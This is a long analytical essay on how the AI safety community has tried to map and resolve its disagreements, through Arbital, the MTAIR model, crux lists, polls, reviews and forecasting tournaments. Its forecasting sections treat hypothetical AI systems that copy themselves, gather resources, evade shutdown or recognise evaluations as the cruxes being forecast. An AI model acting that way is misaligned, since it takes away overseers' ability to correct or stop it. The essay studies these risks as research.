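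The comments beneath Andreev's account give reason to doubt that Arbital was a pure case of undersupply. One person whom the team had asked to write about mathematics never did, but happily answered questions for free on Math Stack Exchange, where somebody asks, you answer, and they thank you. On Arbital this person would have had to choose a topic, imagine an unknown reader and depend on other people's pages. Another commenter, who had startup experience, pointed out that before building anything, the team could have asked people whether they would write for free. Strangers do sometimes write a reference work without pay, as they do for Wikipedia. We can conclude only that few people would write for Arbital as its founders had designed it. Too few people used the claims for us to tell whether a register of that kind helps anybody find a crux, and *What's up with Arbital?*, an earlier statement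 from the team, attributed the failure of the debates to the difficulty of the problem, disagreement within the team and slow progress.

Arbital's site outlasted the company but barely worked by early 2025, and LessWrong's staff moved its public pages to their own site with MIRI's help. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, these pages included about 250,000 words by Yudkowsky. The staff also brought back the claims feature, which resembled a prediction feature LessWrong once had. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* explains that few people had read the alignment articles on Arbital, so the staff chose about twenty and put them in order, with advice from paid test readers.

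One of the imported features, the "lens", suits disputed subjects particularly well. People on LessWrong can now add a rival version of a page on its own tab, instead of rewriting the page and contending with whoever wrote the previous version, as they would on Wikipedia. Two researchers who disagree about corrigibility, the property of letting people correct you, could each explain it without erasing the other's version. However, the site puts the lenses with the most likes first, so an unpopular view may get few readers.

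### From a diagram to a model

Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, drew a single diagram. Its boxes contain hypotheses, arguments, research approaches and ways things could go wrong, and its arrows show which of these support or count against others. One box, for example, is about whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Cottier and Shah did not expect to capture everyone's views but hoped the diagram would help researchers identify their disagreements and discuss them more productively. They left out the misuse of AI, when AGI will arrive, and social questions such as whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure, which one reader thought was a crux for many people.

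Another reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to a box about humans losing out economically. Someone replied a few months after publication that nobody had written down the reason in detail and that the original reason was now uncertain. In October 2021 somebody who had started using the diagram to analyse technology companies found several arrows missing and asked whether it still mattered to anyone's "live models or active plans". A map like this quickly becomes less useful if its makers do not record the reason for each arrow, because nobody else can tell a deliberate choice from a mistake.

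Cottier was by then part of a larger team extending the diagram, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the project for a year, and members from elsewhere worked as volunteers. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, later provided part of its support. The team published a series of posts in 2021 and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). They drew on the literature and conversations with experts, and built the map in software that could attach a probability to each hypothesis and calculate what followed from those probabilities.

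In one branch of the model, for example, people dispute whether the first high-level machine intelligence will be an agent with goals. The answer affects whether it would try to modify itself or design a successor. People also dispute whether it could succeed. Whether it would try and whether it could succeed both affect the chance of a very fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in capabilities, and therefore the chance of catastrophe.

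To turn this branch into numbers, suppose that the system has a 50% chance of being an agent, and that it tries to improve itself with probability 90% if it is one and 20% if it isn't. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The chance that it tries is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%.

Suppose there is also an independent 50% chance that self-improvement is feasible. The chance that the system tries and can succeed is 27.5%. If a very fast takeoff has a probability of 60% in that case and 10% otherwise, its overall probability is

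0.275 × 0.6 + 0.725 × 0.1 = 23.75%.

Finally, suppose that catastrophe follows a very fast takeoff half the time and a slower one 10% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is

0.2375 × 0.5 + 0.7625 × 0.1 = 19.5%.

Each disputed claim started at 50%. The table shows the final figure when we change one of them and leave the other two at 50%.

| Disputed claim | Chance of catastrophe if the claim is 20% likely | Chance of catastrophe if the claim is 80% likely |
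|---|---|---|
| The system will be an agent | 17.4% | 21.6% |
| Self-improvement is feasible | 16.2% | 22.8% |
| A very fast takeoff would end in catastrophe | 12.4% | 26.6% |

If two people at opposite ends of the first row disagreed about whether the system will be an agent, and one persuaded the other, the persuaded person's estimate of the risk would change by about four percentage points. Whether that change matters depends on the decision they face. If both would support a moratorium when the risk exceeds 20%, each of the three claims could be a crux, but with a threshold of 25%, only the last could be.

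The calculation is easy once somebody supplies the probabilities, but the team had to do a good deal of work before they could ask for them. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that asking experts when high-level machine intelligence will arrive is pointless if they mean different things by it or doubt that the concept makes sense. The team therefore began with a method from anthropology, in which a person sorts cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explains why each group belongs together. When they described the method, they had tried it only on themselves and had not worked out how to summarise the results. They also noted that the experts most worth asking were often the ones whose time was most valuable.

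The software was another obstacle, because editing the full model required an expensive licence. The model's stages also didn't suit everyone's expectations. Participants at a workshop on the model thought that one stage, at which AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, fitted badly with a quiet takeover by manipulation and economic pressure. Someone who expects a quiet takeover can't express that view by entering a low probability for the stage, because the low number would be taken as optimism.

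Some of the team later used a simpler structure. In *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), Martin, Chrisman and Englander modelled the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step argument for existential risk in the same software. But according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), people who analyse catastrophic AI risk still mostly deal with contested assumptions by telling stories and comparing scenarios, and seldom state probabilities.

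Modellers who do state probabilities have chosen narrower subjects. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. The modellers divide an attack into steps, estimate the risk without AI, and then ask experts how much a system with given benchmark scores would add at each step. One critic guessed that they would get better estimates by asking cybersecurity experts how much damage to expect in a year. Krys, one of the modellers, replied that in their experience experts give better answers to more specific questions. The critic may be right about accuracy, but if two experts expect different amounts of damage, we can use their answers for each step to find where they disagree, which we couldn't do with yearly totals alone.

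### A list that would not shrink

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published *The Crux List*, a list of questions rather than a diagram. He chose questions on which he was very uncertain or had met strong disagreement, and whose answers could plausibly change someone's estimate of the chance that people lose control of AGI with catastrophic results. The list is so long that he advised against reading it straight through.

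Many of the questions are about facts, such as whether intelligence much above the human level brings much advantage, or whether anyone could shut down an uncontrolled AGI that had copied itself. Others are about what counts as a catastrophe, such as whether the term covers a future in which people lose their sense of purpose and choose to stop having children, or one in which the only way to keep control of AGI is a worldwide dictatorship that forbids it. Two researchers who expect the same future can therefore give very different probabilities of doom. Mowshowitz mentions a Twitter thread that described 20 concrete futures and revealed strong disagreement about most of them.

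He had not managed to reduce the list to a few central questions, and he thought this was because of the subject itself. "There is no compact central disagreement", he wrote, only many that affect each other in complicated ways. If he is right, finding a single crux is unlikely to settle the field's disputes. However, the length of the list is weaker evidence for his conclusion than it looks.

Suppose 40 researchers each have three cruxes. If each researcher's cruxes are drawn at random from 60 questions, a complete list would contain about 52 questions, and two researchers would share a crux only about 15% of the time. If each researcher instead has two cruxes drawn at random from a core of five questions and one from 60 others, the list would still contain about 34 questions, but two researchers would share a crux about 70% of the time. Writing down every crux would produce a long and perhaps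 discouraging list in either case, but in the second, the five core questions would deserve far more attention than the rest.

To tell these fields apart, we would need to know how many people care about each question, which Mowshowitz's list does not record. It would be fairly easy to find out by asking 40 researchers to mark the three questions that matter most to them. His test for including a question was also looser than the definition of a crux, because an answer can shift an estimate slightly without changing any conclusion. And a plain list can't show that some questions depend on others. For example, anyone who becomes convinced that superhuman intelligence brings little advantage can skip much of the rest.

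### Polls and what people think they are answering

A poll counts how many people hold each view. In 2026 a research group called CaML began posting monthly polls about alignment on the Effective Altruism Forum, with funding from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The group wanted to map where the field agrees and disagrees, partly to guide its own research. Readers marked how far they agreed with short statements and could explain their answers in comments. For one poll, the organisers first put the statements to 15 people they described as alignment researchers, and promised a report comparing this panel's answers with forum readers' answers.

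The panel included Scott Alexander, best known as a blogger, and Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, so it was not a sample of technical alignment researchers. It was also small. If nine of 15 randomly chosen researchers agreed with a statement, the true share in the field could easily be from 36% to 80%.

The comments suggest a more serious problem: respondents understood the statements differently. One statement was that if animals still exist in a world with AGI, their suffering will not persist. Some readers took this to mean that there would be no suffering at all, and disagreed because they could not imagine animal life without any. One was alarmed, because the surest way to end all suffering is to end all life. The organisers had meant that suffering would become much rarer, in the sense that we might call hunger a solved problem in France. Someone who expected exactly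 that could have agreed or disagreed with the statement, depending on how they read it.

Another statement was that benchmarks will become useless because models will recognise when people are testing them. One reader asked whether this meant 90% of benchmarks or 99.9%, and by when. He said such details could change his answers to many of the statements from strong agreement to strong disagreement. He suggested making each question precise enough for a forecasting site, though he accepted that fewer people would then answer. Another respondent said they had changed an answer after learning from a comment what the organisers had meant.

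MTAIR's team had spent time sorting cards because it expected this problem. The poll organisers accepted some vagueness to get more answers, and they received more than 60 comments on the previous month's set. Where respondents explained their answers, the reasons are probably more useful than the totals.

### Reviews, a newsletter and a journal

A review goes into more depth than a poll because a knowledgeable person judges whether one piece of work succeeds. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed several posts to get a better idea of what peer review in alignment might look like. At the end of 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tried to get many more people to review alignment work. LessWrong already held a yearly review in which users nominate, discuss and vote on older posts, and that year's discussion included 88 alignment posts from 2021. Habryka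 said that many people, including Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, had told him the field needed more reviewing. He had hesitated to create anything official because alignment researchers did not yet agree on standards and he lacked the time to maintain it.

Shah replied that his view was more mixed. He thought much alignment work was confused or stated its points without arguing for them, but he doubted that reviewers would do better than authors. He expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing, when he would have found comments on the details more useful. Shlegeris felt the same way about reviews on the Alignment Forum. When someone objected that a reviewer need not be better than the author, only prone to different mistakes, Shah agreed that he had overstated his case but did not change his prediction.

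He had commented in detail on several posts in the previous six months, though he guessed that the comments were of little value to anyone but the posts' authors. He also regularly gave private feedback on papers. Making that feedback public would take him perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

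That estimate largely explains why so few reviews exist. If private comments take Shah two hours, a public review would take 20. The extra 18 hours would be worthwhile if 100 people each saved a quarter of an hour by reading it, but not if only 50 did, and many forum posts do not have 100 readers who need a detailed criticism. Shah may therefore have been right to keep his comments private, for the field's sake as well as his own, but that would be the wrong choice for a paper on which dozens of people were about to base their research.

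A review can also record a disagreement without settling it. A member of LessWrong's team argued that if the highest-rated work was controversial, the field would benefit from knowing that. Shah answered that everybody already knew. He thought people agreed on which work was important only within a single school of thought, such as the circle around Yudkowsky and Soares. But he saw some value in reviews that identify which of a paper's technical claims others dispute. Such reviews would be narrower than those most proposals describe, and probably more useful to an outsider.

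Shah had already given the field one public record, the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research and often added his opinion. It lapsed, and he revived it briefly in mid-2022. One participant in the review discussion thought LessWrong could hire someone part-time to write such a newsletter, and that the job did not need Shah's level of skill. Another disagreed, arguing that it is hard to summarise a paper well and harder to have something interesting to say about it. If that is right, money alone would not bring the newsletter back, because the few people able to write it also have the most promising research to do.

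Another participant wanted a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two. Existing venues take months and have few reviewers who know the subject. The journal might also run prediction markets on each paper's eventual influence and give more weight to reviewers who forecast well. An opponent feared that a new journal would divide researchers' attention and preferred to pay for reviews on the Alignment Forum, where they already look.

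The journal's proponent had earlier helped with a failed attempt to improve OpenReview, the software that many machine-learning conferences use for refereeing. The design had grown complicated faster than anyone could build it, as Arbital's had. An independent researcher in the same discussion had talked to several people with ideas for a journal or a conference, but none of them had carried out their ideas, mostly because they were busy and partly because they did not know how to do it well. In Navaie's 2026 pilot, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim, which gives little sign that public reviewing has since become a habit.

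### Machines that read the arguments

Language models can now do some of the work that exhausted the makers of the earlier maps. A project called AMTAIR uses them to read a paper on AI risk, which they can process in minutes, and produce a network of hypotheses and probabilities like MTAIR's. Part of the project's case for automation is that Carlsmith spent months building his model by hand, as *Context and Theoretical Foundations* notes. AMTAIR's *Preface* credits MTAIR's team with showing that people could model such arguments formally, even if the work was "arduously manual".

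Making maps faster does not help if the maps are wrong. *From Prototype to Platform*, AMTAIR's plan for its future, acknowledges that current systems report whether two claims are connected but give no measure of confidence. Later versions are meant to flag doubtful passages for a person to check, and to read graphs and equations as well as prose. The checking may take a long time, because small error rates add up. If a tool gets each connection right 95% of the time and an argument has 15 connections, the whole map will be correct less than half the time.

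Unstated premises, which Koçak and colleagues found behind most of the conclusions in their podcast material, are a harder problem. A tool that maps only what the author wrote will often miss the claim the dispute depends on, while one that fills in the gaps may add a premise the author rejects. Shah knew Yudkowsky's views well and still needed several rounds of correction to summarise them. A machine's first draft would need the same corrections from the same busy people, though correcting a draft might be quicker for them than writing one.

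Opponents may also distrust the mapmaker. One supporter of using AI to improve public reasoning warned that no framing of a question is quite neutral, and that people often suspect a trick, sometimes with good reason, when a seemingly faultless argument leads to a strange conclusion. A sceptic of AI companies has grounds for suspicion if one of those companies built the model used to choose which disagreements go on the map. The mapmaker could run the same papers through models from several companies and publish where the maps differ, but that would not remove a bias that all the models share.

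These tools may be more useful for reducing the burden that Shah described. Much of the extra work of publishing his comments would be explaining them to people who lack the background, and a language model could draft those explanations. He would still have to meet the higher standard he sets for anything with his name on it. If the explaining and the higher standard each account for half the extra work, and the model does all of the explaining, a public review would take him five or six times as long as a private one instead of ten.

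### What kept some of the records alive

Pay was not enough to save Arbital, which had $300,000 and a staff of three. Having one person in charge was not enough either. Shah gave the newsletter a consistent voice, but nobody replaced him when he stopped writing. At Arbital, the programmers often had to wait for Yudkowsky's decisions while he was in charge, and they got lost in discussion after he stepped back.

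The record also needs readers who have a reason to use it. Many people read Yudkowsky's guide to Bayes' theorem on Arbital because they wanted to learn the theorem. Hardly anyone comes to a diagram of alignment hypotheses with a question it would answer. The person who tried to apply Cottier and Shah's diagram to technology companies did have such a question, and that attempt revealed the missing arrows.

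LessWrong's yearly review has several advantages that the other records lacked. The site has paid staff, people visit it for other reasons, and participants contribute a few comments and votes by a fixed date, on posts that many of them have already read. Arb Research's yearly survey of technical work also has a regular date. Arbital's articles gained new readers only after LessWrong adopted them. With so few cases, we can't tell which of these advantages matters most. A review that survives because it is easy to take part in may also not attract the detailed criticism Shah wanted.

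A funder could ensure that a map has readers who need it. Suppose Coefficient Giving asked every applicant for an alignment grant to mark, on a shared map, the two or three hypotheses on which the project's value depends. Applicants would have to learn the map and would complain about boxes that did not fit their views, and the funder would have to pay someone to correct the map before the next round. After a year or two, the funder would also know which hypotheses most of its money depended on. Applicants might mark the hypotheses they thought the funder believed, so it would have to make a credible promise not to reject people for disagreeing with it.

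## Using forecasts to find which cruxes matter

A grant applicant can mark a hypothesis as a crux without saying how far their view would move if it proved false. Probabilities can show how far. Each side gives its probability of an AI catastrophe, then the probability it would give if some nearer event happened and if it didn't. By this standard, a good crux is an event whose outcome we expect to narrow the gap between the two sides. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has paid people to argue about AI risk and then give these kinds of probabilities.

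### What a crux is worth

Suppose Carla thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, while David thinks it is 2%. They consider whether, by 2030, an AI system will escape its developers' attempts to shut it down.

| | Carla | David | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 50% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if the event happens | 35% | 11% | 24 points |
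| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

To work out the gap we should expect in 2030, we need a single probability for the event, and Carla and David disagree about that too. The institute's researchers multiply the two people's odds and take the square root. Carla's odds are 1 to 1 and David's are 1 to 9, so the combined odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. The expected gap is then

0.25 × 24 + 0.75 × 4 = 9 points,

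half of what it is today. This would be an excellent crux, even though the two would end up further apart if the event happened.

If Carla's forecasts are consistent, her present 20% must equal the average of her 35% and her 5%, weighted by how likely she thinks the event is. Suppose David agreed with her that the event is 50% likely, and would move to 3% if it happened and 1% if it did not. The gap would become 32 points or 4 points with equal probability, which averages to the 18 points they started with. In general, if two people agree on how likely an event is, we cannot expect its outcome to narrow their gap, however much they disagree about what would follow from it.

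Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), use a logarithmic measure, which gives more weight to changes near zero than a plain difference does. It starts from the score a forecaster should expect to lose by saying q when the right probability is p:

K(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The disagreement between two people is K(p, q) + K(q, p), and a question's "value of discrimination" is how much we expect its answer to reduce this. By that measure, learning whether the event in the table happens would remove about 70% of Carla and David's disagreement. A question's "value of information" is defined for one person, as the average of K between their probability after the answer and their probability before it. Rosenberg and colleagues compare this with the maximum, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe happens. For example,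 suppose someone at 20% would move to 28% if an event they think 35% likely happened, and to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would give them about 2% of the maximum, which was relatively good among the questions tested.

### Prizes for persuading the other side

The institute began with a four-stage tournament that ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions, took part. They could win prize money for accuracy and were also rewarded if their written reasons improved other people's forecasts.

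*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" over a forecasting tournament that covered nuclear weapons and pathogens as well as AI. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not it led to extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about near-term AI developments but still disagreed about extinction.

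Critics thought the tournament had not been a fair test. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never seen the arguments about extinction from AI and had too many other questions to consider. One participant said that discussion within the teams declined over the months. Another had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If the critics were right, the views of a smaller group that spent longer on AI alone should have moved closer together.

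### Eight weeks on one disagreement

The institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find or test what divides them. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned participants. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic worked the full 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

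The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Participants and staff came up with around 250 ideas for cruxes, and the staff turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour.

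Both sides learned to state the other's arguments well, but their probabilities hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so some of this small convergence came from news events.

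The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. One participant, under the alias Blake, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and another, under the alias Yael, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The combined probability of the finding was 22%, so the expected gap, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure, the question would remove 5.35% of their disagreement.

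This was the typical result for a pair, and for 49 of the 121 possible pairs no other question did better. The question would narrow the gap mainly because the concerned would worry less if nothing alarming turned up. The median sceptic thought a positive finding only 1% likely, though it would have raised their level of concern from 0.1% to 1%.

Some of the shortfall was unavoidable. A consistent forecaster whose estimate is 0.1% cannot see more than a one in ten chance of it ever reaching 1%, because otherwise the estimate would already be higher. A few more years of evidence will also settle only part of a question about 2100. Several cruxes together might remove more of the disagreement, but the institute did not ask how people would react to combinations of events. If ten questions were as good as the best one, and each removed 5% of the disagreement the others left, about 60% would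 remain.

The two groups also wanted different information. Apart from opinions, the concerned wanted to know about solutions to alignment, war between major powers and dangerous abilities, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI interfering in elections. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. One version was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Christiano, Soares and Shah, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. For the typical pair, learning the answer would increase disagreement by about 10%, because the researchers will probably not change their minds and the concerned would then become more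 worried.

In both groups, the median member expected to learn nothing about AI risk from the answers to six of the questions. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. People who argue about these topics to settle how dangerous AI is could probably spend the time better.

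Much of the disagreement between the groups was about timing, and their views of the distant future were closer. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work. Over the next thousand years, the concerned gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

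### Asking experts to draw the connections

The institute's third study tried to get better questions from the start. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to build simplified networks of events, in which the probability of each later event depends on earlier ones. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on a public forecasting site, describes a study that ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The site invited anyone to forecast this and the four events that had proved most informative about it. Events on the trees included a doubling of deep-learning revenue every two years until 2030 and the shutdown of an AI system because it had sought power.

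A tree can represent the combinations that the adversarial collaboration left out. But three yes-or-no events have eight combinations, and the 33 quick questions would have had more than eight billion. Somebody has to decide which connections to ignore, and two people who disagree about AI may want to ignore different ones. The trees are therefore most useful for choosing questions. Some ideas from the trees went into the pool for the adversarial collaboration, where the best question removed only about a twentieth of the typical disagreement.

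### What events have changed since

Most of the cruxes from 2023 have deadlines in 2030, which matters particularly for the best one. Evaluators could report the dangerous abilities on any day, but a negative answer isn't possible until the end of 2030. Most of the expected convergence would come from a negative answer, so that convergence could not have happened yet.

Two people who agree on a crux could still disagree about whether the event it describes has happened. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the study on LessWrong, a reader asked whether an AI system would "evade being deactivated" if it started new copies of itself when somebody switched one off, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder.

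More is known about the 2022 tournament, because 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the scores that language models later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
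| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' predictions were less accurate. The superforecasters had also predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts had predicted 2030, but it happened in 2025. Somebody who had trusted the two groups equally should favour the experts by between two and three and a half to one after seeing the result on any single benchmark. We should not multiply these ratios together, because a better language model will tend to score higher on all three benchmarks. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered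 subjects other than AI.

These surprises did not have to change anyone's mind about extinction. In 2023 the median sceptic had already given a 0.12% chance of catastrophe whether or not AI reached the standard set in a question about its ability to write software. A sceptic who thinks that killing everybody is hard, or that society will react in time, can accept that progress was faster than expected and keep nearly the same estimate of the danger.

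Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half the variation in their forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's own answers accounted for the other half. Some experts believe that using AI to improve AI development will lead to an explosion of capabilities. The institute designed a later wave of the panel, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, to get forecasts about this.

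The clearest evidence of movement comes from a question the panel answered in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times.

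| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months without a moderator's help. Both groups moved in the same direction, but the superforecasters moved faster. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AGI is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts, in both cases assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. They expect AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. They forecast that the longest task AI could complete at that reliability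 by the end of 2026 would take a person about three and a half hours, but before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached three hours and six minutes.

This convergence is about how capable and important AI will be, and the panel is much larger than the 2023 group of 22 people and was chosen differently. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity may think it will be either dangerous or quite safe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later wave in which the panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people. If the institute asks this again in a year or two, the answers will show whether views of the danger are converging too.

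### Whether the numbers can be trusted

Nobody will ever be able to score most of these forecasts usefully. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% over one who put it at 25% by only about four to three, and if it does not, there will be nobody to compare them. Most of what we know about forecasting skill comes from questions about politics that were open for a couple of years at most. A good record on those may be only weak evidence of skill at forecasting events eighty years away.

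The conditional forecasts are weaker still. Participants in the adversarial collaboration considered a question about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes on the question, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%, but after an hour the median was 17%, lower than with no disasters at all. Concerned participants also said that particular new policies would hardly change their estimates, but several then lowered them because governments had started to pay attention. With only 11 people on each side, much of the ranking of questions could be due to chance, although a few questions near the top held up when Rosenberg and colleagues checked.

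A survey can also mislead if its questions differ slightly from what readers want to know. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, then reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects 20% of colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 20% for a scenario they think impossible. The institute revised its wording after the critic titotal and others pointed this out, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

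The participants may not have represented the camps either. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the sceptics partly because they were collaborative and had put the chance of extinction below 1%, and the concerned partly because they could explain their views. This leaves out engineers who have never read the arguments and researchers who refuse to discuss them. It also leaves out most of the disagreements within AI safety, since Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, would both have been in the concerned group. That group's initial estimates ranged from 4% to 65%, a wider spread than the gap between the two groups' medians. The institute could run the same study within the concerned group.

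The most serious difficulty is that people can agree that something will happen but disagree about what it means. When participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. The split ran through both camps. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a similar problem with tests of how well AI can do AI research. The measurements are improving, but experts still disagree about what they imply. As the example of Carla and David showed, an event can't be expected to close such a gap if both sides think it equally likely.

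Such disagreements often reflected different starting points. Sceptics tended to list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list what would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the first approach gives a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives 94%. Learning the truth about one step does not settle which list to write. This resembles a deep disagreement, though the participants could at least explain each other's approach.

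People who disagree often think with different basic concepts, so a shared list of questions can miss what divides them. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that one person take the structure of another's argument, put in their own probabilities and calculate the result. A sceptic who does this with a concerned colleague's argument might get a high risk estimate and have to say which part of the argument is wrong.

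### The price of a better list

The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration worked about 1,200 hours in total, if we treat the median hours as averages. At an assumed $50 an hour, their time would cost about $60,000, not counting pay for the moderators and analysts. Those hours are nearly six times what Soares counted for himself, and would have been enough for about 300 conversations like the one between Christiano and Alfour.

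For that money, the institute got people who turned up, finished the work and could explain views they rejected. Since pay had solved the attendance problem, the lack of convergence is better evidence of low yield than Conjecture's project was. But the study also estimated how much each crux matters and to whom, which conversations seldom do. Christiano and Alfour identified several cruxes, but a reader still cannot tell whether settling one of them would move either man by one percentage point or by thirty.

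Some of this would be easy to add to an ordinary conversation. Two people who have found three candidate cruxes could each spend half an hour writing down how likely each claim is and what they would believe about the risk if it were true or false. They should repeat this a week later. If their answers have changed as much as the ones about AI disasters did, they do not yet know how much their cruxes matter.

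## How much agreement a field needs

Several philosophers of science have argued that a field benefits when its members pursue different ideas, and researchers who agree too early may all make the same mistake. People who organise discussions of cruxes usually assume that AI safety would do better if its researchers agreed on more. If the philosophers are right, some coordination work could do harm even when it succeeds.

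### Dividing researchers between approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community should divide its members between rival theories. The forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* quotes one of his hypothetical examples, in which the evidence just before noon on 23 April 1787 favoured the phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, Lavoisier did an experiment that reversed the figures. If every chemist had followed the evidence, all of them would have backed phlogiston that morning and switched to Lavoisier's theory as soon as they heard the news. Each would have behaved sensibly, but until noon nobody would have been developing a theory that was almost as likely to be right.

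We can estimate what a community loses this way. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to alignment, X and Y. With unlimited effort, X would reach its maximum chance of success, 60%, and Y would independently reach its maximum, 40%. If n people work on an approach, its chance of success is its maximum multiplied by 1 − 0.7^n, so each extra person adds less than the one before.

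| Working on X | Working on Y | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58.3% |
| 9 | 1 | 62.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 66.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 67.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 66.6% |

All ten could agree that X is the better approach and still do best by sending four people to work on Y. Someone who cared only about the field's success would volunteer to switch, since the first person to move from X to Y raises the chance of success by more than four percentage points.

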